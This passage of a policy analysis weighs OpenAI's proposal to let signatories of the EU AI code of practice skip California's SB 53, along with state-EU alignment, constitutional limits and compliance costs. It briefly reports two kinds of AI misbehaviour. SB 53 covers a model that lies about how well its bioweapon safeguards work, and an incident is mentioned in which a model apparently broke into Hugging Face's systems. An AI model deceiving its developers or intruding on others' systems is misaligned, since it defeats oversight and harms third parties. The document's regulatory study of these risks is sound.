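1. The code already contains duties similar to those California was considering.
2. A company that signs the code, or makes a federal agreement, will go on to meet its commitments.
3. Federal and European bodies can run safety tests that a state cannot.
4. Duplicate rules burden American companies without making anyone safer.

Lehane never stated that signing leads to compliance, but the conclusion depends on it, because he asked California to accept the signature itself.

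### What the code leaves out

Lehane claimed only that the code's requirements are "similar to many being contemplated in California", which is accurate. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the proposal as a free pass for companies that comply with "looser" guidelines. That description is unfair, because the code is stricter than SB 53 on outside evaluation and acceptable risk, though Transformer was right that signatories need not publish their safety documents in full.

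But Lehane wanted an exemption from all of California's requirements, and the code does not match all of them. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes the duty to report dangerous deception by a model as a world first. In its example, a developer has controls to stop a model from helping to build a bioweapon, and finds during routine testing that the model is lying about how well they work. The developer must tell the state if the lie materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The code has no clear equivalent, and it protects whistleblowers less than SB 53 does.

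Lehane's claims about overlap and burden are also in tension. If the code already makes a company do most of what California's law requires, complying with that law should add little work. If it adds a lot, the law must require things the code does not, and an exemption would give those up. Lehane could reply that the burden lies less in the work than in answering to a second regulator, which may read the same document differently and impose its own penalties. That burden is real, but shared definitions and forms would remove part of it without exempting anyone.

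### What a signature proves

The Commission does not treat signing the code as proof of compliance, so Lehane was asking California to trust a signature more than the EU does. nomadsvagabonds objects that California would have had fewer ways to enforce the code than the EU has. Under Lehane's wording, California would have had none, because a signatory would have counted as compliant whatever it did after signing.

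Lehane's wording also leaves unclear whether a company that signs only part of the code would be exempt from all of California's law. xAI, for example, has signed only the safety chapter.

According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI broke its own safety framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework requires special safeguards for some models with that rating. The allegation may be wrong, but SB 53 makes OpenAI's framework binding, so California's attorney general can investigate and seek a penalty if it is right. Under Lehane's proposal, OpenAI's signature on the code would have ended the matter in California, whether or not the company had followed its framework.

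A company could also offer different models in different places. Suppose Corley, the invented developer with $10 billion in revenue, signs the code and sells an older model in Europe, but releases a newer, more capable model only in the United States. If Corley never plans to offer the newer model in Europe, the AI Act probably does not cover it. Corley's signature would still exempt that model from California's law, leaving it without binding safety rules in either place.

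The federal route is weaker still. As nomadsvagabonds points out, CAISI agreements are voluntary arrangements for particular tests, mostly about national security. The results may be classified, and California cannot enforce the agreements. Under Lehane's proposal, a company could let CAISI test one model for hacking ability and then have no duty under state law to publish a safety framework or report incidents. Even a company that refused to sign the code, as Meta did, could have qualified this way.

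### Tests that a state cannot run

Lehane's stronger argument was that some safety tests need secret information and national security expertise that states lack. nomadsvagabonds, who rejects most of the letter, agrees that California should not itself test models against classified biological threats. California's Office of Emergency Services is not an AI laboratory and was not an obvious choice to run SB 53. In a *Scaling Laws* interview (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener recalled that finding an agency to administer the law took some effort, and said that agencies often resist such work.

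However, SB 53 does not require California to test any models, and CAISI's expertise cannot replace incident reports, whistleblower protection or the power to sue a company. A federal tester might find that a model can write dangerous malware, but the public would still not know what the developer had promised to do about it.

Lehane also suggested that states give companies an incentive to work with expert agencies. That is sensible, but an exemption from the whole law is a very large incentive. A company that has worked with CAISI can already take credit for it in the transparency report SB 53 requires.

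### Whether a second law adds safety

In a post accompanying the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". Lehane feared a repeat of the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which OpenAI blames for making housing much harder to build. nomadsvagabonds answers that SB 53 has no project-by-project reviews and gives opponents no special way to halt a project in court. The comparison seems weak, since a developer can release a model under SB 53 without waiting for the state's approval.

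Lehane also argued that Chinese companies are unlikely to obey state laws and would gain from rules that burden their American competitors. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reads the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. On that reading, the laws apply to Chinese developers too, though enforcing them would be difficult. Lehane's proposal would not make enforcement easier. It would help American companies only by relieving them of duties, so the benefit depends on what those duties cost.

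SB 53's supporters thought the extra work would be small. Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, described it as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic made the same point in a letter of support reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It added that, without the law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

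A legal duty can improve safety even if every company already does what it requires, because a company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. But the code can also prevent companies from dropping such practices, at least once the Commission enforces it. This is therefore a stronger argument against exempting companies that have only a CAISI agreement than against exempting those that have signed the code.

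The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet had more specific complaints. The trade groups objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, and thought it unnecessary to send the state a risk summary every three months. The legislature could have dealt with each complaint without mentioning the EU.

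OpenAI's Lehane wanted California to exempt smaller developers, while the trade groups argued that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size.

### Recognising performance instead of a signature

The best answer to the critics is to count what a company does under the code towards its state duties, but keep the state's own penalties. California could adapt its existing equivalence clause for federal rules. Under that clause, a company that fails to meet the recognised federal rule breaks state law. The state would list which measures in the code can replace which state duties. A company relying on those measures would have to apply them to every frontier model it offers in California, including models it does not offer in Europe. It would also have to send the state copies of the relevant documents it gives the AI Office.

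| Objection to OpenAI's proposal | Does recognising performance answer it? |
|---|---|
| Signing is not complying | Yes |
| California cannot enforce a European commitment | Yes in law, but the state still has to discover the breach |
| A company can offer different models outside Europe | Yes, if the measures apply to every model offered in California |
| The code requires less publication | No, unless California keeps its own publication duties |
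| CAISI agreements are voluntary | No, because an agreement may contain no duty that California could enforce |

California would also have to interpret the code. Suppose Corley concludes that the remaining risk from a new model is acceptable, and the AI Office doesn't object. California's attorney general might still think the company's criteria are too loose. If the state had to accept the AI Office's view, it would give up part of its authority, but if it could ignore that view, Corley would again face two interpretations of the same rule. As a compromise, California could treat a formal decision by the AI Office as strong evidence of whether a company complied, but give no weight to the office's failure to object.

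This form of recognition would save companies much less work than OpenAI's. California would still need its duties on publication, deception by models, internal use and whistleblowers, because the code either lacks them or has weaker versions. The code could mainly replace reports of incidents that both sets of rules cover and parts of the safety framework, which a company can already base on its European one. The work saved may not justify the trouble of designating parts of a foreign code.

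### Relying on European enforcement

Recognition could also make Californians' safety depend on how well the EU enforces its rules. If California had treated signing the code as compliance when SB 53 took effect, a company that signed the code and ignored it could have gone unpunished in both places for seven months, until the Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026. The risk continues after that date because the AI Office may have too few staff and EU legislators could weaken or delay the rules.

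On the other hand, recognition could let California benefit from expertise it lacks. The AI Office sees unredacted documents and can demand access to a model, while California usually sees only what companies publish. California's enforcement is not obviously better. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

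Two imperfect regulators should catch more breaches than one. If each independently had a 40% chance of noticing a particular breach, at least one of them would notice it 64% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, since both rely heavily on what the company tells them. If signing the EU code were enough to satisfy California law, California would have no reason to look for breaches, and that gain would be lost.

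California could require companies to share with it, in confidence, their European filings and any order from the AI Office to correct a breach. This would give the state much of the benefit of European expertise without giving up its own enforcement. It would need staff who understand the documents, but reading a report takes less expertise than producing one.

### What California adopted

The legislature weakened SB 53 in the weeks after Lehane's letter, but not in the way he had proposed. According to nomadsvagabonds, the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the requirement for annual outside audits on 29 August. The audits would have started in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in July that they would check whether developers followed their own safety protocols.

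Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to cover only incidents that cause harm.

The final law does not recognise the EU's code. Its only equivalence clause covers federal rules on incident reporting, and the Assembly committee thought this clause might lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard.

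OpenAI welcomed the result as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). The clause is narrower than that description suggests.

### Where the bill's author, sponsors and other companies stood

In the interview with Frazier and Rozenshtein, Wiener said he would ideally like a functional federal government to regulate AI, but he opposed a weak federal law that also blocked stronger state laws. He agreed that 50 different state laws would be undesirable and thought states should work together on consistent rules, though he said it would be arrogant to expect them all to copy California.

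Encode AI, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (24 September 2025) presented the bill as the kind of basic protection that lawmakers had failed to provide when social media arrived. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, argued that OpenAI's proposal could have exempted the company and other major developers from key safety and transparency requirements.

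Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's Calvin in August 2025 for his private communications about SB 53. Calvin accused the company of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that there were legitimate questions about Encode because it had backed Musk in the case and had not fully disclosed its funding. Encode denies that Musk funds it. The dispute helps to explain why the sponsors distrust OpenAI's later support for SB 53, though it doesn't affect the merits of recognising the code.

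Anthropic supported the bill in September 2025, although it would have preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws. It particularly liked that the bill relied on disclosure instead of detailed technical requirements.

McKay reports in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* that Meta and OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. Trade groups that represent some of these companies, including CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, urged Newsom to veto it. After he signed it, Meta called it "a positive step".

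Google's position on recognising the code is harder to establish. Project Liberty reports that Wiener asked Google, Meta and OpenAI for their views in July 2025, and that most of the industry stayed neutral in public. This suggests that Google did not openly oppose the bill.

### How OpenAI's position changed

| Date | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Asks California to exempt developers that sign the EU's code or make a federal safety agreement |
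| September 2025 | Welcomes SB 53's route to recognising federal rules, after Newsom signs the law |
| April 2026 | Supports Illinois's SB 3444, which would limit developers' liability |
| May 2026 | Publishes a governance framework designed to match the three state laws |
| July 2026 | Urges states to pass matching laws that include independent audits |
| August 2026 | Asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
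| September 2026 | Supports four more California bills and mandatory federal rules |

Like the 2025 letter, the Illinois liability bill, SB 3444, relies on EU rules: it would protect companies that agree to be bound by the EU's requirements. One critic told Fortune (2026) that this was "a very weak requirement" for near-total protection from liability. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, according to PPC Land.

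OpenAI's support for SB 315, the Illinois law that passed, was a bigger change. It requires yearly independent audits, like the ones California had removed from SB 53. According to Crowell & Moring, OpenAI called the law "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". The law is also close to California's and New York's, which gave OpenAI a practical reason to support it. CNHI reports that industry lobbyists had urged Illinois legislators to help establish a "de facto" national standard.

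Under the strategy OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states pass similar laws and Congress eventually makes their common requirements national. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed safety frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits as the core of such laws. Lehane still wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, as he had in 2025, but he no longer asked states to exempt companies that worked with those experts.

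The Hugging Face intrusion then led OpenAI to call for a stronger SB 53 on 21 August 2026. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to many policymakers.

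In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a company should promptly notify the affected parties when its model breaks into their systems. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to tell Hugging Face about the intrusion, but not necessarily California. Lehane supported federal reporting requirements for other serious incidents.

Lehane also wrote in September that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. He left out that, according to The Next Web, the company supported the bill only after Newsom had signed it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports, as McKay does, that the company lobbied against the bill in 2025.

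Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, suspected in 2025 that the real aim of the company's talk of harmonisation was to "make the number of bills go down". His suspicion fits the August letter better than OpenAI's conduct a year later, when it endorsed four more California bills, including one to create a process for approving independent safety assessors. A company could still support matching state laws as a way to get a single national law.

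OpenAI has also changed what it means by harmonisation. In 2025, it meant accepting a company's signature on another framework in place of state duties. In September 2026, Lehane wanted states to adopt common safeguards and wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". His July and September posts do not mention the EU's code. He now calls for compatible international standards for measuring what models can do, keeping them under human control and deciding when their development should slow or stop.

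## Whether states would be importing European law

One objection to alignment is that it would let officials in Brussels make American policy. This combines two claims, that the state laws copy European ideas and that the EU would control what those laws require. There is little evidence for the first claim. The second depends on how a state writes its law. A state that copies a European rule can still change it, but one that automatically accepts each new version of the EU's code gives up some control.

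### The Brussels effect and a forecast from 2022

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. The effect is de facto when companies that must follow an EU rule in Europe also follow it elsewhere, often because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. It is de jure when other governments adopt similar rules. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had both effects.

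Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to the AI Act when it was still a proposal. They tentatively expected both the de facto and de jure forms for parts of the Act. They argued that the de facto form was more likely if the EU market was large, its rules were strict, its regulators were capable, customers would keep buying even if compliance raised prices, and separate versions were expensive to make. Complying only in Europe is expensive when a rule changes how a company trains a model, but cheap when it changes only the user interface.

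Siegmann and Anderljung thought the US was unlikely to copy EU law on a large scale, because it had rarely done so before. One exception was REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which reformers cited in California, Massachusetts, Maine and Congress. If European AI rules did reach the US, Siegmann and Anderljung expected states to adopt them first and the federal government to follow.

They also warned that similar laws do not prove a Brussels effect, since two governments may adopt the same solution because they face the same problem. Researchers have to show that the EU helped cause the other government's decision, by checking who acted first and tracing how the idea spread.

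### What has happened since

Most of the forecast concerned "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring software and medical devices. The EU has postponed the duties for those uses, so it is too early to test that part. Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that the EU might add rules for foundation models, which it did.

For frontier models, the de facto effect is hard to observe. If a company tests whether a model can help with weapons because the code requires it, and sells the same model in Ohio, Americans benefit from the test too. But companies can easily write different documents for different regulators, as Anthropic did for California. Signatories may also keep their European filings confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of them apply the code's measures to models they don't offer in Europe.

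The de jure forecast seems to fit the order of events better. Three states adopted laws that share several duties with the EU's, and a federal draft then took up the core of those laws, as Siegmann and Anderljung predicted. But the timing gives less support to a European origin, because California's legislature voted for written safety protocols and incident reports in SB 1047 in 2024, at about the time work on the code began.

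OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom partly fits another route they described, in which companies already bound by EU rules lobby their own governments to adopt the same rules. The fit is only partial because OpenAI asked for an exemption, not for a law imposing the code's duties on everyone. They had found only one clear past example of this route, an environmental management standard.

### The evidence that the rules evolved together

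CSIS doubts that the EU exported its regulatory model and argues that the American and European rules developed side by side, with many of the same people involved. Its first piece of evidence is the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, which President Biden's 2023 executive order set and the state laws use. The EU's negotiators, who were writing their own rules at around the same time, used the order as a benchmark but chose a threshold ten times lower. If the states had been copying the EU, they would probably have used its number. AB 1, the California bill of December 2026, would adopt the European figure, so it is a better candidate for European influence than SB 53, though the number alone does not show why the bill's author chose it.

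Several experts were involved in both the US and EU efforts. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047. Shortly after Newsom vetoed it, Bengio began chairing the group that worked on technical risk mitigation for the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani was vice-chair of the code's transparency group and a lead writer of the report that shaped SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues list Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2022 forecast, among the reviewers of their draft. The same few companies lobbied on both sides of the Atlantic. Many of the same civil society groups also took part, some with money from the same philanthropists.

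Legislators on both sides could also draw on what companies had already promised. In May 2024, more than a year before the EU published its code, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a pledge to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks. CSIS also cites a 2025 study in which Oxford researchers compared companies' public safety frameworks with the code and found a great deal of agreement.

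This is good evidence against simple copying, but weaker evidence against any European influence. Someone who works on a European code and a Californian report in the same year can carry ideas in both directions, and CSIS accepts that EU policy may have had some effect. Laura Caroli, one of its two authors, now advises a political group in the European Parliament, so a sceptic might discount her view that the US is not importing European rules, but readers can easily check the dates and names.

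California at first tried to go further than the EU. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found California's SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. The clearest copying was between states, when New York replaced much of its own law with California's text.

### Those who see a European model

*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, comes closest to the opposite view. It presents the three state laws as a coordinated set that pulls American regulation "toward a legal construct comparable to the EU's AI Act". It likens the laws to product-safety law, in which the legislator defines the product and who is responsible for it, requires a check before sale, and makes companies report what goes wrong.

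Most of that comparison is between a federal draft and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The center concedes that the Act treats general-purpose models separately and that they do not fit the pattern, but these are the models the state laws cover. It also judges the federal draft stricter than the EU's rules, because the draft requires an outside assessment where the EU often accepts a manufacturer's own declaration. It argues that the two systems are becoming alike, not that the states copied the EU's.

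Federal officials have objected to state AI laws on different grounds. In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and not "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in WLF 2026, the blog of the Washington Legal Foundation). He was objecting to the number of separate regimes, and that objection applies equally to a state that copies Europe and one that writes its own law. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, warned Congress about "parochial, unneighborly state laws", which is nearly the opposite of calling them foreign.

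In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan based their draft federal law on the same core as the state laws. They probably would not have done so if they saw that core as a European import.

The Trump administration has made the sovereignty argument about climate policy. In a lawsuit over California's carbon market, it accused the state of pursuing "an independent foreign policy in the area of greenhouse gas regulation", as quoted in Legal Planet's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Cap-and-Trade Lawsuit Against California* (2020). In February 2026, after Newsom signed a climate and energy memorandum with the United Kingdom, Trump said it was "inappropriate" for the British to be dealing with Newsom. The administration would probably object in the same way to a formal AI agreement between California and the European Commission, but probably not to a shared definition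 of an incident.

### Copying a fixed text or following a changing one

Who can change a rule matters more for self-government than where it came from. If California copied the code's rules on outside evaluators into a statute, later EU changes to the code would not affect California law unless the legislature adopted them. The same would be true if the statute referred to the code as published on 10 July 2025. But if it referred to the code "as amended", every European revision would take effect in California automatically.

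Suppose California accepts compliance with the code in place of part of its own safety-framework duty, and in 2029 the EU drops the code's minimum standard for protecting model weights. A company that follows only the weaker version would still qualify if California's statute refers to the code as amended, but not if it refers to the 2025 text. If the statute refers to the code as amended, the EU's change would lower California's standard without a decision by any Californian official.

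A stricter European revision would be less of a problem because recognition is optional, so a company that disliked the new duty could go back to following the state's own rule. It could not do that if California made the code compulsory "as amended", and the sovereignty objection is strongest in that case. Such a law might also breach the state's constitution, since state courts often limit how far a legislature can hand lawmaking power to an outside body.

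A drafter can easily leave open whether a state law refers only to the present EU code of practice or also to future versions. The Illinois liability bill that OpenAI supported, for example, refers to safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which could cover both.

A fixed reference goes out of date when the code is revised, so companies would follow the new code in Europe while California still recognised the old one. California might avoid this by adapting the approach it uses for its carbon market. Before the state can link its market to another government's, the governor must make formal findings, including that the other programme is at least as strict as California's. The state's air regulator can end the link if the partner stops meeting California's requirements.

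A state could treat the code the same way, with an agency approving each new version only after finding it strict enough. Companies might have to work with two versions for a few months, which seems a small drawback if it keeps the decision in the state. State officials could also comment while the EU is drafting a revision, though they would have no vote on it. Siegmann and Anderljung recommended that governments and companies outside the EU take more part in its rule-making.

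### State laws that affect business elsewhere

The Constitution limits what states can do even on subjects where Congress has passed no law. No court appears to have ruled on whether any of the three frontier-AI laws is constitutional, and none of the cases below concerned AI. The claims below about the EU's code are therefore inferences from those rulings, except where a named author has published the argument.

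The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or excessively burden interstate trade, even if Congress has not legislated. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very cramped conditions, wherever the farm is. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on companies elsewhere. The producers asked the U.S. Supreme Court for a rule against almost any state law that controls business outside the state in practice. All nine justices rejected that rule, and the ban survived.

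The decision left some room for other challenges. Under an older test, a court can strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), five justices thought the producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden, and six thought courts can weigh burdens against benefits. The two majorities differed, so the producers still lost. The Court also did not settle what happens when two states impose conflicting duties on the same company.

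A state that copied the code would probably be safe under this decision if it treated local and outside developers alike. Recognition should be safer still, because it gives companies an extra way to comply. Alignment between states would also reduce the legal risk that the Court left open, because companies can't easily complain of conflicting duties if the duties match.

a16z, in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, makes the case for tighter limits on state AI laws generally. The venture capital firm, which invests in AI companies, argues that states cannot treat federal inaction as "a blank check for imposing their parochial preferences". It accepts that states may set standards for businesses within their borders. After the pork case, a challenger would need to show discrimination or a very heavy burden. It would not be enough that a Californian rule changes how a company works in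 Texas.

### When a state strays into foreign policy

States also face limits because foreign affairs belong to the federal government. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred state agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Congress had since passed its own sanctions and given the President discretion over them, and the state law interfered with that federal policy. *United States v. California* (2020), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, recounts evidence in *Crosby* that American allies had protested and that Japan and the EU had filed complaints at the World Trade Organization.

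Congress has passed no similar law on AI safety, so *Crosby* does not now prevent states from copying or recognising the code. The EU would be unlikely to object to a state adopting the EU's rules. Other trading partners might object, or the federal government might say that the state was weakening its position in trade talks.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more worrying for states because it concerned a disclosure law. California had required insurers to reveal some of their foreign records to help residents with Holocaust-era insurance claims. The President was already handling such claims through agreements with foreign governments, and the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that California could not enforce its law.

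A state AI law would be open to the same challenge if it conflicted with a clear federal foreign policy. For example, if the President agreed with the EU that neither side's regulators would rely on safety filings made to the other, a state law that recognised filings made to the EU might be preempted. An executive order about American regulation, such as the one Trump signed in December 2025, is a weaker basis for a challenge because it mainly concerns domestic policy.

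### California's carbon deal with Quebec

*United States v. California* is the closest case on a state working with a foreign regulator. California limits companies' greenhouse gas emissions and lets them trade permits. Since 2014, companies in California and Quebec have been able to use permits from either place. Joint auctions raised about $12 billion for California in six years.

The federal government argued that the deal was an illegal treaty or compact. States may never make treaties, and they need the consent of Congress for a compact with a foreign power. In March 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that the deal was neither. It looked for four features of a compact:

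- the deal takes effect only if both sides act;
- it is limited to a region;
- it creates a joint body with regulatory power;
- neither side can change its rules or leave on its own.

The court found none of them. California had changed its rules more than five times without consulting Quebec, and Ontario had joined the market and then left.

In July, the court rejected a separate claim that California was intruding on foreign affairs. It agreed with the federal government that the programme went beyond a state's traditional responsibilities, partly because the legislature had written that it wanted to encourage other countries to act. But the government also had to show real interference with its foreign policy, and it offered no concrete evidence. The President's wish to negotiate a "better deal" on climate was not a definite policy that could override state law. The government had also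 claimed interference with foreign commerce, but it dropped that claim before the court ruled on it.

A single trial court made this decision, and the United States appealed in September 2020, according to Climate Case Chart's *Federal government's lawsuit challenging California's greenhouse gas emissions cap-and-trade agreement*. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *California’s Cap and Trade Agreement with Quebec* says the Supreme Court would probably uphold the deal if it used the test for agreements between states. It warns that a ruling against the deal could cast doubt on hundreds of agreements between American states or cities and foreign governments.

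### Applying the cases to the EU's code

Every entry in the table is inference, and assumes that Congress has not acted.

| Case | Copying the code's text | Recognising compliance with the code | Signing an agreement with the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| *National Pork Producers* | Probably allowed if local and outside companies have the same duties | Probably allowed on the same condition | Says little about agreements with foreign bodies |
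| *Crosby* | No conflict without a federal statute | No conflict without a federal statute | No conflict without a federal statute |
| *Garamendi* | Low risk unless it conflicts with a clear foreign policy | Somewhat more risk, since the state relies on a foreign scheme | Most risk, especially if the President has made his own agreement with the EU |
| *United States v. California* | No agreement, so the compact rules do not apply | Probably allowed if the state can stop at any time | Probably allowed if it is non-binding and creates no joint regulator |

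An agreement is the riskiest choice, but the degree of risk depends heavily on its terms. If California's Office of Emergency Services and the AI Office agreed to consult each other and share incident reports, and either could leave at will, the arrangement would look much like the Quebec deal. If they instead set up a joint board whose decisions bound California, and California could leave only with the Commission's consent, the arrangement would look much more like a compact that needs Congress's approval.

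Even a loose agreement would be easier to attack than California's carbon-market agreement with Quebec. In 2020 the court stressed that California had dealt with a province. An AI agreement would be with the European Commission, which acts for a union of 27 countries. The court also noted that federal officials had only recently begun to object to the carbon market. If an administration objected to an AI agreement from the first day and could show that the agreement had disrupted trade talks, it would have the evidence that was missing in 2020.

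A state could lower the risk through the way it explains its law. The court judged the purpose of California's climate programme from the legislature's words, and dismissed governors' speeches as "typical political hyperbole". The law would be easier to defend if the legislature wrote that it was recognising the code to protect Californians and save companies duplicate work than if it announced an ambition to lead the world on AI safety.

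The Commission may be unable to share companies' confidential information with a US state, because the AI Act requires a confidentiality agreement first and it is unclear whether a state could sign one.

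## Compliance costs and what alignment would save

The main practical argument for aligning state law with the EU's code of practice is that it would spare companies duplicate work, but nobody appears to have measured how much. Existing estimates cover related questions, such as what one law costs on its own or what overlapping regulators cost companies in general. Most of them suggest the saving would be small for the very large companies that have to comply in full with both.

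### Three kinds of cost

A company that must obey several safety laws pays for:

- the safety work itself, such as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons;
- documenting that work in frameworks, model reports and incident reports;
- adapting the documents to each regulator, which includes checking definitions, redacting passages and keeping to separate deadlines.

Aligning the laws mainly lowers the cost of adapting documents for different regulators. Corley, a hypothetical developer with $10 billion in revenue, tests a new model for dangerous abilities once, however many governments want the results, and has to write at least one full account of the tests. Alignment saves it money if every regulator accepts the same account.

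Alignment could also make a company spend more on safety. If California copied the code's requirement for outside evaluators, companies that already follow the code would pay little extra, but Meta, which has not signed it, might have to hire some. The tests might well be worth the money.

### A simple model of overlap

Suppose that documenting a company's safety work for one regime costs C, and that a share s of this work carries over to each further regime. The company pays C for the first regime and (1 − s)C for each of the others. The total for n regimes is then:

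C[1 + (n − 1)(1 − s)]

The table applies this to four regimes, the EU and the three states. The values of s are invented.

| Share of work that carries over (s) | Cost of four regimes | What perfect alignment would still save |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4C | 3C |
| 0.5 | 2.5C | 1.5C |
| 0.8 | 1.6C | 0.6C |
| 1 | C | Nothing |

If the laws had nothing in common, perfect alignment would save 3C. If they already share 80% of the work, it would save only 0.6C. This is still more than a third of what the company spends on documents, but documents are usually a small part of the total cost. Suppose Corley spends $100 million a year on safety work, and C is $2 million. At s = 0.8 it spends $103.2 million in total, and perfect alignment would cut this to $102 million, a saving of about 1%.

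The model wrongly treats every pair of laws as equally similar, when the state laws are much closer to one another than to the EU's rules. Suppose instead that Corley pays C for its European documents, another 0.4C for the first state, and 0.1C for each of the other two, since it can reuse the first state's documents. The total is again 1.6C.

Suppose California alone rewrites its law to match the code, so that California adds only 0.1C to the European cost. New York and Illinois still have the old text, so the first of them adds 0.4C and the second 0.1C. The total is still 1.6C. On these numbers, a state that aligns with Europe by itself saves companies nothing, but if all three states aligned together, the total would fall to 1.3C.

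The model also leaves out contradictions between laws. If one law required what another forbade, a company might need two versions of a product, which could cost far more than a second set of documents. The state laws and the code rarely conflict in this way, since a company can usually satisfy both by following the stricter one. The model doesn't count the cost of changing the rules either, although companies that have already written documents for the present laws would have to revise them.

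### Estimates for the European rules

Many of the cost figures quoted for the AI Act have little to do with frontier models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), a paper arguing that companies should automate compliance, cites one estimate that compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both estimates are for AI systems, such as hiring software, rather than the general-purpose models underneath them. The 17% figure dates from 2021, before the EU added its rules for general-purpose models.

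The official figures have the same limitation. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission's original impact assessment put the maximum cost for companies at €10,000. The Commission has since accepted that several of its estimates may have been too low. It also estimated that its proposed amendments to the Act would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year, nearly all of it from relaxing a duty to train staff in using AI and delaying the rules for high-risk systems. None of the savings listed in the briefing comes from the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission does not appear to have published an estimate of what the code costs a signatory.

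The closest European estimate is the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit. It covers a draft article on general-purpose models proposed by the European Parliament, and counts only the work the article would add to what companies already did. It assumes that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, paid at San Francisco rates, plus outside evaluators, technical documentation and a quality management system.

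| Training compute (FLOPs) | Internal evaluations | Outside evaluations | Documents and quality management | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | About €483,000 | €137,948 | €360,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the state laws apply, compliance costs total about €1.4 million, compared with an investment of about €2 billion. About a quarter of the €1.4 million is for documents and quality management. The rest pays for evaluations, which would still be needed after aligning the laws.

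The percentages are low partly because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips as investment in a single model, although a company can reuse them. Spreading the hardware costs over four such models would raise the share at 10^26 from 0.07% to about 0.26%, which is still small.

The estimate has more serious weaknesses. The Future Society called it preliminary and based it partly on costs in other industries, such as car approval and medical devices. It left out the cost of cybersecurity, which could be one of the most expensive parts of the code. The memo also argued for stricter rules than those under negotiation, which gave The Future Society a reason to want a low figure. Even so, the true cost would have to be more than ten times the estimate to reach 1% of the investment in a model of this size.

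### What California counted

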